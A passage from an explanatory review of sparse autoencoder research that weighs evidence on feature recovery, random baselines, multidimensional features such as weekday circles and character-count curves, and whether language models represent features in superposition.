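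Setting L0 too low has the same effect, even in a large enough dictionary. Suppose feature 2 now also occurs alone on a fifth of inputs, and the autoencoder has two latents but may use only one at a time. The error is lowest when one latent lies along w₂ and the other is turned 22.5 degrees from w₁ toward w₂, so that it also covers inputs where both features are active. If L0 is too high, good reconstruction no longer requires finding the true features. When both latents may fire on every input, any two directions in the plane with w₁ and w₂ between them can reconstruct every input exactly. Researchers working with a language model don't know the correct L0, so they cannot be sure of avoiding either problem.

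### When theory predicts full recovery

Features can also be lost when an autoencoder has exactly the right directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified autoencoder with no offsets or sparsity penalty and the same weights for encoding and decoding. It assumes that features activate independently and that overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The paper proves that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error under these conditions.

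The latents can still have the wrong values, through effects that Cui and colleagues call feature shrinking and feature vanishing. In one of their examples, two features with opposite directions have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, and the latents are 0.2 and 0. In another, three features lie 120 degrees apart with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0. The researchers also prove that recovery becomes complete as the chance that any given feature is active approaches zero, and that in this limit the solution is unique if there are as many latents as features. Almost no input then has more than one active feature, so features rarely interfere with each other.

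They conclude that an autoencoder can only approximate the features at realistic levels of sparsity. But the two examples lose information for different reasons. Opposite features with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 give the same activation as one feature with a strength of 0.2, so no method could tell the two cases apart from the activation alone. In the triangle, strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give the same activation as 0.4, 0.2 and 0, because equal amounts of all three features cancel out. A solver given the directions could find this second, sparser answer. The autoencoder's answer of 0.3, 0 and 0 is worse, and only this extra loss comes from the encoder. Where the network gives two inputs the same activation, the original strengths can't be recovered from it, so superposition in the strict sense fails on those inputs too.

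Cui and colleagues also propose weighting the loss more heavily on dimensions that seem to mix fewer features. On Pythia-160M this raised an automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across layers. The score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written description of the latent, so a latent can score higher without being closer to a true feature.

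### Good reconstruction with little recovery

The proofs concern the best possible autoencoder, but training may find a much worse one. Korznikov and colleagues tested trained autoencoders on synthetic data built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data, though a researcher studying a real model could not know either number. All features were equally common in one version of the data, while in the other a few were common and most were rare, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

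They compared TopK with three other designs. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents over a batch of inputs, so the number can vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains several nested dictionaries together. For BatchTopK, they counted a feature as matched if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its direction. The table's SynthSAEBench column gives the average cosine similarity they found between true and learned directions for autoencoders with an L0 of 100. The features in SynthSAEBench are correlated.

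| Design | Features recovered, equally common | Features recovered, mostly rare | Average similarity, SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.375 |

The three designs that failed on equally common features still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would accept as reasonable. With mostly rare features, all four designs explained about 71% but recovered almost exclusively the most common features. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has recovered the true features. This also supports the doubts that the DeepMind team and Subhash and Josh had about using reconstruction error to measure progress.

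The large gap between TopK and BatchTopK is harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. The true directions could be learned when the features were equally common, so the data don't explain the other three designs' poor results. The result also doesn't show that sparse dictionaries in general must fail. TopK's advantage may matter less in practice, because TopK did not stand out in the team's later tests on a language model.

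If autoencoders miss rare features, sparse probes are poorly suited to tasks about unusual concepts. A dense probe learns the concept's direction from labelled examples, so the concept doesn't need to be common in ordinary text.

### An oracle with the true directions

When an autoencoder fails on artificial data, either the learned directions are wrong or the encoder estimates the feature values badly. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues built an oracle, an iterative sparse-coding solver that is given the true directions. They trained a classifier on the recovered feature values to predict whether one feature's strength exceeded 0.5, and tested it only on combinations of features that never appeared in training.

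The oracle's accuracy on the new combinations was about 97% at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 features. The data contained superposition throughout, so superposition alone did not make the task impossible. Sparse autoencoders did much worse, and their latents gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations.

The team then kept the autoencoder's learned directions and replaced its encoder with the iterative solver. Recovery did not meaningfully improve, even when the solver started from the encoder's output. The encoder did make errors, but the learned directions were too far from the true ones for a better encoder to help much. This result weakens the argument in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that the encoder's single pass is the main limitation.

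More data didn't help the autoencoders either, and they remained behind the linear probe at every sample size. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the feature strengths and updating the feature directions, did improve. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 active at once, its correlation with the true features rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples.

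Classical dictionary learning also shows that the advantage premise can hold. With up to 500 features, it reached an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. The probe had learned from features that happened to occur together in training, and interference caused errors when they were combined differently. A sparse method with good directions avoided much of this error. But at 5,000 features, the directions found by classical dictionary learning had an average cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the true ones, and it recovered features about as poorly as the autoencoders did. A language model may have far more features than that, so switching to this older method would not solve the problem at scale.

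In the oracle experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the solver began to succeed at about 2k·ln(d/k) dimensions, where d is the number of features and k the number active. By this rough rule, the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues would need about 200 dimensions, twice as many as it had. Even a solver with the true directions would probably misread many of those inputs, although TopK's results showed that the directions could be learned. The same rule doubles the earlier estimate for a million features to about 1,840 dimensions, which is still fewer than a typical model has.

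In the analysis by Cui and colleagues, the best autoencoder has the right directions and its error comes from reading them imperfectly, but the autoencoders trained in these experiments have the wrong directions. The results may differ because the proof assumes that the features are arranged in neat polygons, or because training stopped at a poor solution. Neither study includes the parent and child features that cause absorption.

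### Random dictionaries on a real model

On a language model, researchers cannot compare latents with known features, so they rely on indirect measures such as interpretability and probing accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder would score if training could not change an important part of it. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value and trains only the encoder.
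- The frozen encoder keeps the random encoder rows and trains the thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random start stays at 0.8 or more.

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Random guessing would score 0.5 on the probing tests. Causal editing measures whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts unchanged.

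| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The average interpretability score was 0.90 for the trained BatchTopK autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, so good scores on the usual measures do not prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They suggest that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

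The claim that the baselines match the trained autoencoder is too strong. It relies on choosing the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across three layers of two models, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than a frozen version in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 of the comparisons and at causal editing in 20. With five latents, the trained version in the table scores 0.349 above chance and the best baseline scores 0.297 above chance, about 15% less.

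The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. The frozen decoder is paired with a fully trained encoder, and probes use the encoder's outputs. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn, as long as each direction keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature. But even if a feature is perpendicular to a direction's starting point, the direction can still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the decoder has plenty of room to learn.

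The frozen encoder is the most informative control for probing because its latents respond to random directions. A probe using one of its latents scores 0.138 above chance, compared with 0.221 for the trained autoencoder. Training therefore produces more than a third of the benefit, and the rest comes from random directions and a good choice among them. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

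Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a judgment of the method. Their results also limit what researchers can infer about superposition from a downstream benchmark. If a largely random dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score depends only weakly on how well the dictionary recovers the true features, and even less on how the network arranges them.

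### Whether repaired autoencoders do better

If the fault lies with the autoencoder, a better one should do better on practical tasks. The clearest case is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bussmann and colleagues designed to reduce absorption. It orders its latents and trains several nested dictionaries at once, each of which must reconstruct the activation without the latents that come after it. The Gemma-2-2B version had five dictionaries, the smallest containing the first 2,048 latents and the largest all 65,536.

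If the smaller dictionary in the parent and child example contains only latent 1, it reconstructs (1 − d)w₁ when both features are active, with a squared error of 1 + d². Absorption now adds p₁₁d² to the expected error and reduces the penalty by λp₁₁d, if the penalty is counted once. The loss is lowest at d = λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the child's latent absorbs 5% of the parent's contribution instead of all of it.

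On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for Matryoshka. The average number of latents per first letter fell from three to one. Matryoshka explained slightly less variance (70% versus 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that absorption and related faults come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental limits.

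Nesting does not solve every recovery problem. In a toy model with 20 features arranged in a tree, a Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly, but it did no better than most other designs in the tests of Korznikov and colleagues, which involve many overlapping directions that nesting does not separate. The smallest dictionary is also narrow by design, so it is prone to the hedging problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that different training runs will find the same latents.

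Bussmann and colleagues then compared Matryoshka with six other designs on SAEBench, a public set of tests for sparse autoencoders. They report that Matryoshka did considerably better on two tests of whether latents isolate a concept. One removes a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions, much as SHIFT does. The other removes the latents for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work. Matryoshka also did best at low L0 when probing with a single latent on 35 tasks, and it beat BatchTopK at every L0. Its results mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse.

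This supports the claim that some failures came from the tool, but the repair was compared only with other sparse autoencoders. It helps on these tasks, but the results don't show whether it is enough to beat a dense probe or another simple baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues had found only a slight and statistically insignificant improvement across newer designs. In the DeepMind study, fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only half the gap to the dense probe.

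Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons of sparse autoencoders that include both a better dictionary, found by classical dictionary learning, and a probe on raw activations. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, classical dictionary learning averaged 95.8% accuracy, the raw probe 95.6% and a TopK autoencoder 94.6%. Dictionary learning beat the raw probe on six of the eight tasks. On Pythia-70M, it led both the raw probe and the autoencoder by only about 0.2 points. The gain over the autoencoder on Gemma is what we would expect if the autoencoder were at fault for the weak performance, but the lead over the raw probe is too small to matter in most applications.

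The raw probe is already close to perfect on some of these tasks, which leaves little room for a larger lead. The tasks also don't test inputs that combine known features in new ways, the condition under which a good dictionary clearly beat a linear probe on artificial data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts. Until someone builds one, the case where superposition most plausibly gives sparse methods an advantage remains untested on a language model.

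## Evidence that features are not single sparse directions

Those tests used artificial data built from single directions, so they could not show what happens if a language model's features take another form. The format premise is that each feature is one direction with a scalar strength. Both sparse autoencoders and the original account of superposition rely on this premise, since the toy model in that account gives every feature one direction. If the premise is false, that could count against the account of superposition as well as against sparse autoencoders.

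Superposition, as Shi and colleagues define it, requires only that feature directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover the features. Evidence would contradict superposition if it showed that a network has no more features than dimensions, or that no decoder can recover overlapping features. Evidence that some features are not single directions only narrows the hypothesis, either to the features that are or to a version that allows other shapes.

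### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A feature that combines latitude and longitude is reducible if the two vary independently. A position on a circle is irreducible because both of its coordinates are usually nonzero and knowing one limits the other to at most two values.

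"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for candidate multidimensional features by grouping sparse autoencoder latents whose decoder columns pointed in similar directions, then reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the reconstructions for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B, an open model, also had circles for days and months.

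The team then tested whether models use these circles by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

For the patching test, they fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a unit circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token. When they tried points throughout the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

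In Mistral's layer 8, patching in the plane found by the autoencoder also made the model favor the new answer, by an average of 2.01 logits (the raw scores it gives to tokens), compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the prompts. When the team reused both planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave 2.32 and the fitted one had almost no effect. A group of latents can therefore recover a feature that no single latent represents. This is evidence against treating each latent as a feature, but not against the dictionary as a whole.

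The patching test shows that the circle is enough to determine which day the model uses. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on the circle alone, because the averaging removed any other information about the day. It also doesn't show that the model does its arithmetic on the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and others, who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle for the calculation. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and could not say why.

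"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" proposes a revised hypothesis in which an activation is a sum of many low-dimensional features, each in its own subspace, with the subspaces nearly perpendicular to one another. One such feature is a circle that represents the days of the week. The circle doesn't contradict the equation in the toy model of superposition, since its two coordinates could be two ordinary features. But these would be nonzero at almost every position on the circle and would depend on each other, unlike the sparse, independent features of the simplest toy model. The circle therefore limits how widely the original account applies, but it is still compatible with superposition.

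The claim that features may be multidimensional predicts little by itself, because any group of directions spans a subspace and the whole activation space could count as one large feature. Requiring features to be irreducible makes the claim testable, though Engels and colleagues had to replace this strict requirement with a graded measure for real activations. A more specific prediction is that if the circle of weekdays represents time continuously, a point between Monday and Tuesday should also represent a time.

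Engels and colleagues had some evidence that positions between days on the circle of weekdays represent the time of day. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts for clock times in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the activation about as far. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the circle's plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not in the gaps between days.

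With prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations mostly stayed near the line from the circle's centre through one of the two days, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. They moved inward as the day became less certain, and at even odds they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. This resembles the original format premise, in which the direction identifies the feature and the length gives its strength.

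The prediction of a continuous feature failed for weekdays, and seven overlapping directions may describe the circle better. Weekdays are a hard case for continuity because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave quantities that vary continuously, such as colour, to later work.

### Correlation as a rival explanation

If the days are separate features, something else must explain why they lie in order around a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) attribute such circles to correlations between one-dimensional features. They trained the toy model's autoencoder on Wikipedia passages, each represented only by which of 10,000 common words it contained. Each word was one feature with a value of 0 or 1, so the data contained no circular features. When the autoencoder compressed the words into 1,000 dimensions, the directions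 for the twelve months still formed a circle.

When two words usually occur together, as neighbouring months often do, interference from one helps to reconstruct the other. The standard picture instead treats interference as noise that the ReLU must remove. Suppose two words always appear together and share one dimension, each with a direction of length 1/√2. Each word's readout is ½ from itself plus ½ from the other, which sums to the correct value of 1. The sum of the squared weights is 1, whereas two separate dimensions would need 2. Prieto and colleagues found more of this sharing in narrow layers and under weight decay (a common training penalty on large weights).

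In their data, for example, the autoencoder could hardly reconstruct the word "Beatles" when it appeared alone, but surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. Elhage and colleagues had already seen correlated features distort the toy model's regular shapes and sometimes merge, but said they were far from a full theory of this.

On this account, the circle is a product of superposition, so it should disappear when the layer has enough dimensions, and it did. In a simpler test, twelve features formed a circle when the layer had fewer than six dimensions and opposite pairs when it had six to ten. When it had twelve, each feature had its own dimension. The account is incompatible with the idea that networks always keep overlaps between features small.

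The patching results of Engels and colleagues fit either explanation, because moving from Monday to Thursday on the circle could also mean switching one feature off and another on. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. They trained a small network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, using each pair of cities only once so that the pairings gave no correlation to exploit. The network still formed a map, representing the two coordinates as numbers. Keeping only the directions that encode these coordinates reduced its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%.

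This test separates the two explanations in small networks, but nobody has settled the question for the circles in language models. Consecutive months also appear together in text, so both explanations predict the same order. Varying a language model's width would be more informative, since a circle caused by limited space should fade as the model gets wider.

The rival account also matters for probes. A linear decoder could explain 98% of the variance in the month features, even though their directions overlapped. When correlation makes overlapping features easy to decode, a sparse method has little room to do better than a dense one.

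### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a continuous feature. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text wrapped at a fixed width. To do this, the model must track the number of characters since the last line break. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

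Ten latents in a dictionary of 10 million covered this curve. One responded to counts of about 35 to 55, for example, and another to about 45 to 65. Usually two were active at a time, and together the ten reconstructed all 150 positions well, with slight kinks. The team then changed the count in a prompt by moving the activation within the six dimensions, which changed whether the model started a new line.

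The curve helps to explain how the model compares the current count with the line width, which is not obvious from a list of ten latents. A linear map can rotate a curve, but it can only stretch, flip or shift a quantity represented along a single direction. One of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, and the match is strongest when a line is nearly full. Before this rotation, the cosine similarity between matching counts and widths was at most about 0.25, and afterwards it was close to 1.

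*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways for a dictionary to represent a curve. A small group of latents can span the space that contains the curve, or many latents can each cover a short stretch of it. Sparsity favours short stretches, as the example of a circle shows. Four latents, pointing both ways along two axes, reconstruct every point exactly but usually need two active at once. Ten latents spaced evenly around the circle can approximate any point with one active latent, losing about 3% of the variance. With twenty, the loss falls below 1%.

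Training can therefore favour dividing a curve into more pieces as the dictionary grows, even though the network has no separate feature for each piece. Real dictionaries need not divide a curve endlessly, however. Gurnee and colleagues found similar counting latents in dictionaries of different sizes, with some further splitting by line width.

A dictionary that covers the character-count curve well can still do badly as a sparse probe. A latent that responds to counts of 35 to 55, for example, is inactive at both 20 and 100 characters, so it can't be used to distinguish them. A linear probe on the full activation explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. Dense probes therefore have an advantage here even when the dictionary reconstructs the activations well, because the count is not represented as a single sparse direction.

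The curve doesn't contradict superposition either. Counts a moderate distance apart had negative similarity, and counts further apart had positive similarity again. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this pattern to fitting many positions into few dimensions, and observe that it looks like interference if one describes the curve by its latents. Both descriptions include the overlap, but one takes a latent as the basic unit and the other takes the whole curve.

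### What autoencoders leave unexplained

Interpretability researchers call the part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct "dark matter". It appears to have structure rather than being only noise, so it may be evidence about the network's features. Bricken and colleagues could detect prompts about biological weapons from this residual alone, and Google DeepMind found that larger autoencoders extract new concepts from what smaller ones leave behind.

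*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-2 small dictionary of 1,536 latents that included one for the phrase "make sure", while a dictionary half the size had no similar latent. On inputs where this latent fired, the smaller dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Some of the smaller dictionary's error therefore comes from concepts it lacks, which is a fault of the sparse autoencoder.

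A larger dictionary may not help if the residual comes from dense components, which vary on almost every token instead of being mostly zero. The character count is one example. Gurnee and colleagues point out that its six dimensions are active so often that they are less suitable for sharing with other features.

A sparse dictionary can handle a dense component in two dimensions, as in the circle example. But if the component can point in any direction within 20 dimensions, the closest of 10,000 random latents in that space still leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained. The error stays within the same 20 dimensions on every token, and a linear map from the activation can predict nearly half of the error.

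Even if a residual is partly predictable, a dense component may not have caused it. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the penalty on latent size also leaves a scaled-down copy of each feature in the residual, and a linear map could predict that too. Removing the penalty should reduce this error but not error from dense components. If dense components turned out to be common, they would violate the autoencoder's assumption of sparsity and limit superposition to the remaining dimensions, where sparse features could still overlap.

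### Latents that divide into smaller pieces

Leask and colleagues asked whether latents are canonical units, meaning that they form a unique and complete list and none can be divided further. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma-2-2B. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, an inserted latent had added information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the latent duplicated information already there, and the team could swap it for the matching latents instead of adding it.

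Both kinds of latent were present, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Some latents in the larger dictionaries also resembled several in the smaller ones, which suggested that they were combinations of those smaller-dictionary latents. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes with six features. A small dictionary could have a latent for each feature, but a larger one could have a latent for each of the nine coloured shapes, such as "blue square", and reconstruct any of them with one active latent instead of two.

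The team looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder columns of the first. The first had 49,152 latents and the second had 2,304, with about four active for each column. The second explained 55% of the variance in those columns. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's pieces picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

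This is good evidence that many latents are not basic units. It doesn't show that the smaller pieces are basic, since the second autoencoder is also trained to favor sparse descriptions and leaves 45% of the variance unexplained. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

Their results count against the autoencoder, because a network with ordinary features could produce them. But if there is no correct list of features, it is harder to say what superposition means. Suppose three colours and three shapes each have their own perpendicular direction, and every input contains one coloured shape. These activations are not in superposition if we count the colours and shapes as six features, but they are if we count the nine coloured shapes, whose directions overlap in six dimensions and which a ReLU decoder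 can recover exactly. The claim that features are in superposition is therefore definite only once something, such as how later layers use the activations, determines which features to count.

### Two arguments about what a list of features omits

In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Jake Mendel argues that the positions of features in activation space carry information that descriptions of the features leave out. He imagines an autoencoder with no reconstruction error and a clear description of every latent. He says that if someone rebuilt the activation space from the descriptions alone, placing the features in any nearly perpendicular directions, the copy would be less useful to the model. He points to the clustering of related latents and to the weekdays, whose order he considers more important than the fact that they share a plane.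 The decoder matrix would give the positions but wouldn't explain them.

He sees three possible outcomes: there may be only a separate explanation for each shape, a general theory of how features are arranged may supplement superposition, or a new theory may replace it. He gives substantial probability to replacement because autoencoders might work even if directions were not the basic units. For example, if similar sentences lie close together in some space, a sentence about a blue boat will be near sentences about other blue things and sentences about other boats. A clustering method would find both groups, even though they result from how the space represents meaning and are not its basic units.

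A defender of superposition could reply that the descriptions of features, together with the correlations between them, determine all the structure that matters. Mendel mentions this reply but thinks it doesn't explain the order of the weekdays either. A later reviewer of his post objected that a full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the arrangement itself and contains all its interesting parts. Prieto and colleagues found that correlation alone produced the order of the months, which supports the reviewer, but that the network arranged cities according to what it had to calculate, which supports Mendel. His argument therefore shows that the usual account is incomplete, but not that it is false. It will be easier to test once someone proposes a theory that predicts a new arrangement.

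In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team questions whether features account for everything a network computes. He accepts that networks represent many features as directions, but doubts that they represent all or nearly all features this way. He also doubts that every such direction has a simple meaning. For example, a network could use a direction as a counter within a longer calculation, and nobody could understand that direction just by reading the texts that activate it.

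Smith's main argument, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can act on knowledge without storing it explicitly. A chess program needs some representation of the board, but it may follow the rule for moving a knight through many small mechanisms, with no single variable that represents the rule. Similarly, when the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another after a long search, the preference exists as a variable, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Smith concludes that a complete list of features could still miss a goal or a tendency to deceive.

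AlphaZero's search is a weak guide to language models, and Smith himself would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside one. His argument shows what is possible, but not how much of a language model's computation works this way. It is compatible with superposition, which needs only some features to be directions, but Smith rejects the larger hope that finding all the features would explain the network.

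In the discussion of *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith agreed that it is hard to test the linear hypothesis in isolation and suggested making this more of a research priority. The strong claim can at least be refuted, since a mechanism that is hard to describe in terms of directions would count against it. He warned that people could protect the claim by defining "feature" more vaguely, which he called a common move.

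## What supports superposition apart from downstream tasks

Smith's warning about vague definitions also applies to superposition, because how strong the evidence is depends on how much the hypothesis claims. If the main evidence for superposition is that sparse autoencoders seemed to work, their failures on downstream tasks remove much of the reason to believe it, but those failures matter less if there is evidence from other sources.

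### What the early successes showed

The best-known successes came from two Anthropic papers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) trained autoencoders on a 512-neuron layer of a very small language model. Larger dictionaries kept producing new readable latents, and the paper concluded that 512 neurons can represent tens of thousands of features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) assumed superposition from the start and applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet.

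Neither paper tested superposition independently. "Tens of thousands" is a count of latents, which can split or combine the network's features, and the work on Claude assumed superposition from the start. Readable latents could still be indirect evidence for superposition, but only if they would be less likely without it. One way to test this is to fit autoencoders to an untrained network.

### Autoencoders on random transformers

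In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (A transformer is the type of network behind modern language models.) They compared five versions of each model, which differ in their token embeddings and other weights.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
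|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New random noise each time a token occurs | Trained |

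The autoencoders were TopK autoencoders with 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions and 32 latents active per token. For each autoencoder, the team sampled 100 latents and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe what activated each one. The model was then given texts with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the latent. The interpretability score is the AUC of these judgments.

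On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random version's reconstruction measures were also mostly closer to the trained version's than to the control's. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much data gave similar results on the two models where the team tried it. On Pythia-1B, an autoencoder with only twice as many latents as dimensions, and four latents active at a time, reconstructed activations clearly worse but had a similar interpretability score.

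The latents differed between trained and random models. In one fully re-randomised model, a latent at layer 20 fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which share only that token. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the latents there represent more abstract properties. In random models it was generally lower and did not grow in this way. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

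Training also makes more difference in some settings than in others. *Towards Monosemanticity* reported that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues likewise found fairly low scores for their small random models, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. They also cite work on chess models, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A tactic such as a knight fork depends on the whole position, so a latent that recognises one token cannot detect it.

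Heap and colleagues suggest, in defense of autoencoders, that the latents may correctly describe structure that random networks inherit from their inputs. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of D are overlapping directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the strengths, so the output is a sum of the same sparse features.

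The input tokens fit this description. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its 6.9-billion-parameter version has 4,096 dimensions. Even random embeddings give each token its own direction, and the cosine similarity between two of these directions is typically only about 0.016 in magnitude. Each position contains one token, so a decoder can easily tell which one it is. The tokens are therefore in superposition before any training, and the dictionary has enough latents to give each token its own. The control supports this explanation. It kept the trained weights and removed only the fixed link between each token and its vector, and the score fell to chance.

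Another possible explanation is that random networks make their activations look sparse whatever the input. The team made artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Autoencoders recovered these features almost perfectly with the right sparsity penalty. They also reconstructed the data with far fewer active latents than they needed for Gaussian noise, which has no sparse features. But the difference nearly disappeared after both kinds of data passed through a small random network. Good reconstruction from few latents is therefore weak evidence that the input contained sparse features. The team left open which of the two explanations matters more in transformers.

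On either explanation, readable latents and good reconstruction are poor evidence that a model has *learned* to put features in superposition. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Better evidence comes from experiments that change the model's behaviour, such as SHIFT, because a random network has no useful behaviour to change. Those experiments show that some latents affect what the model does, but not that the model has more features than dimensions. Random transformers, like the partly frozen autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues, show how high a score can be without the property it is supposed to measure.

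### Neurons that share phrases

Observations of polysemantic neurons first motivated the superposition hypothesis. Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024) quotes Elhage and colleagues as saying that they only suspected superposition in real networks, and that their best check was whether the toy models' predictions matched observations. Polysemantic neurons are often observed. Chan cites an attempt to automatically describe the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, in which short descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. But polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, so such counts don't establish it.

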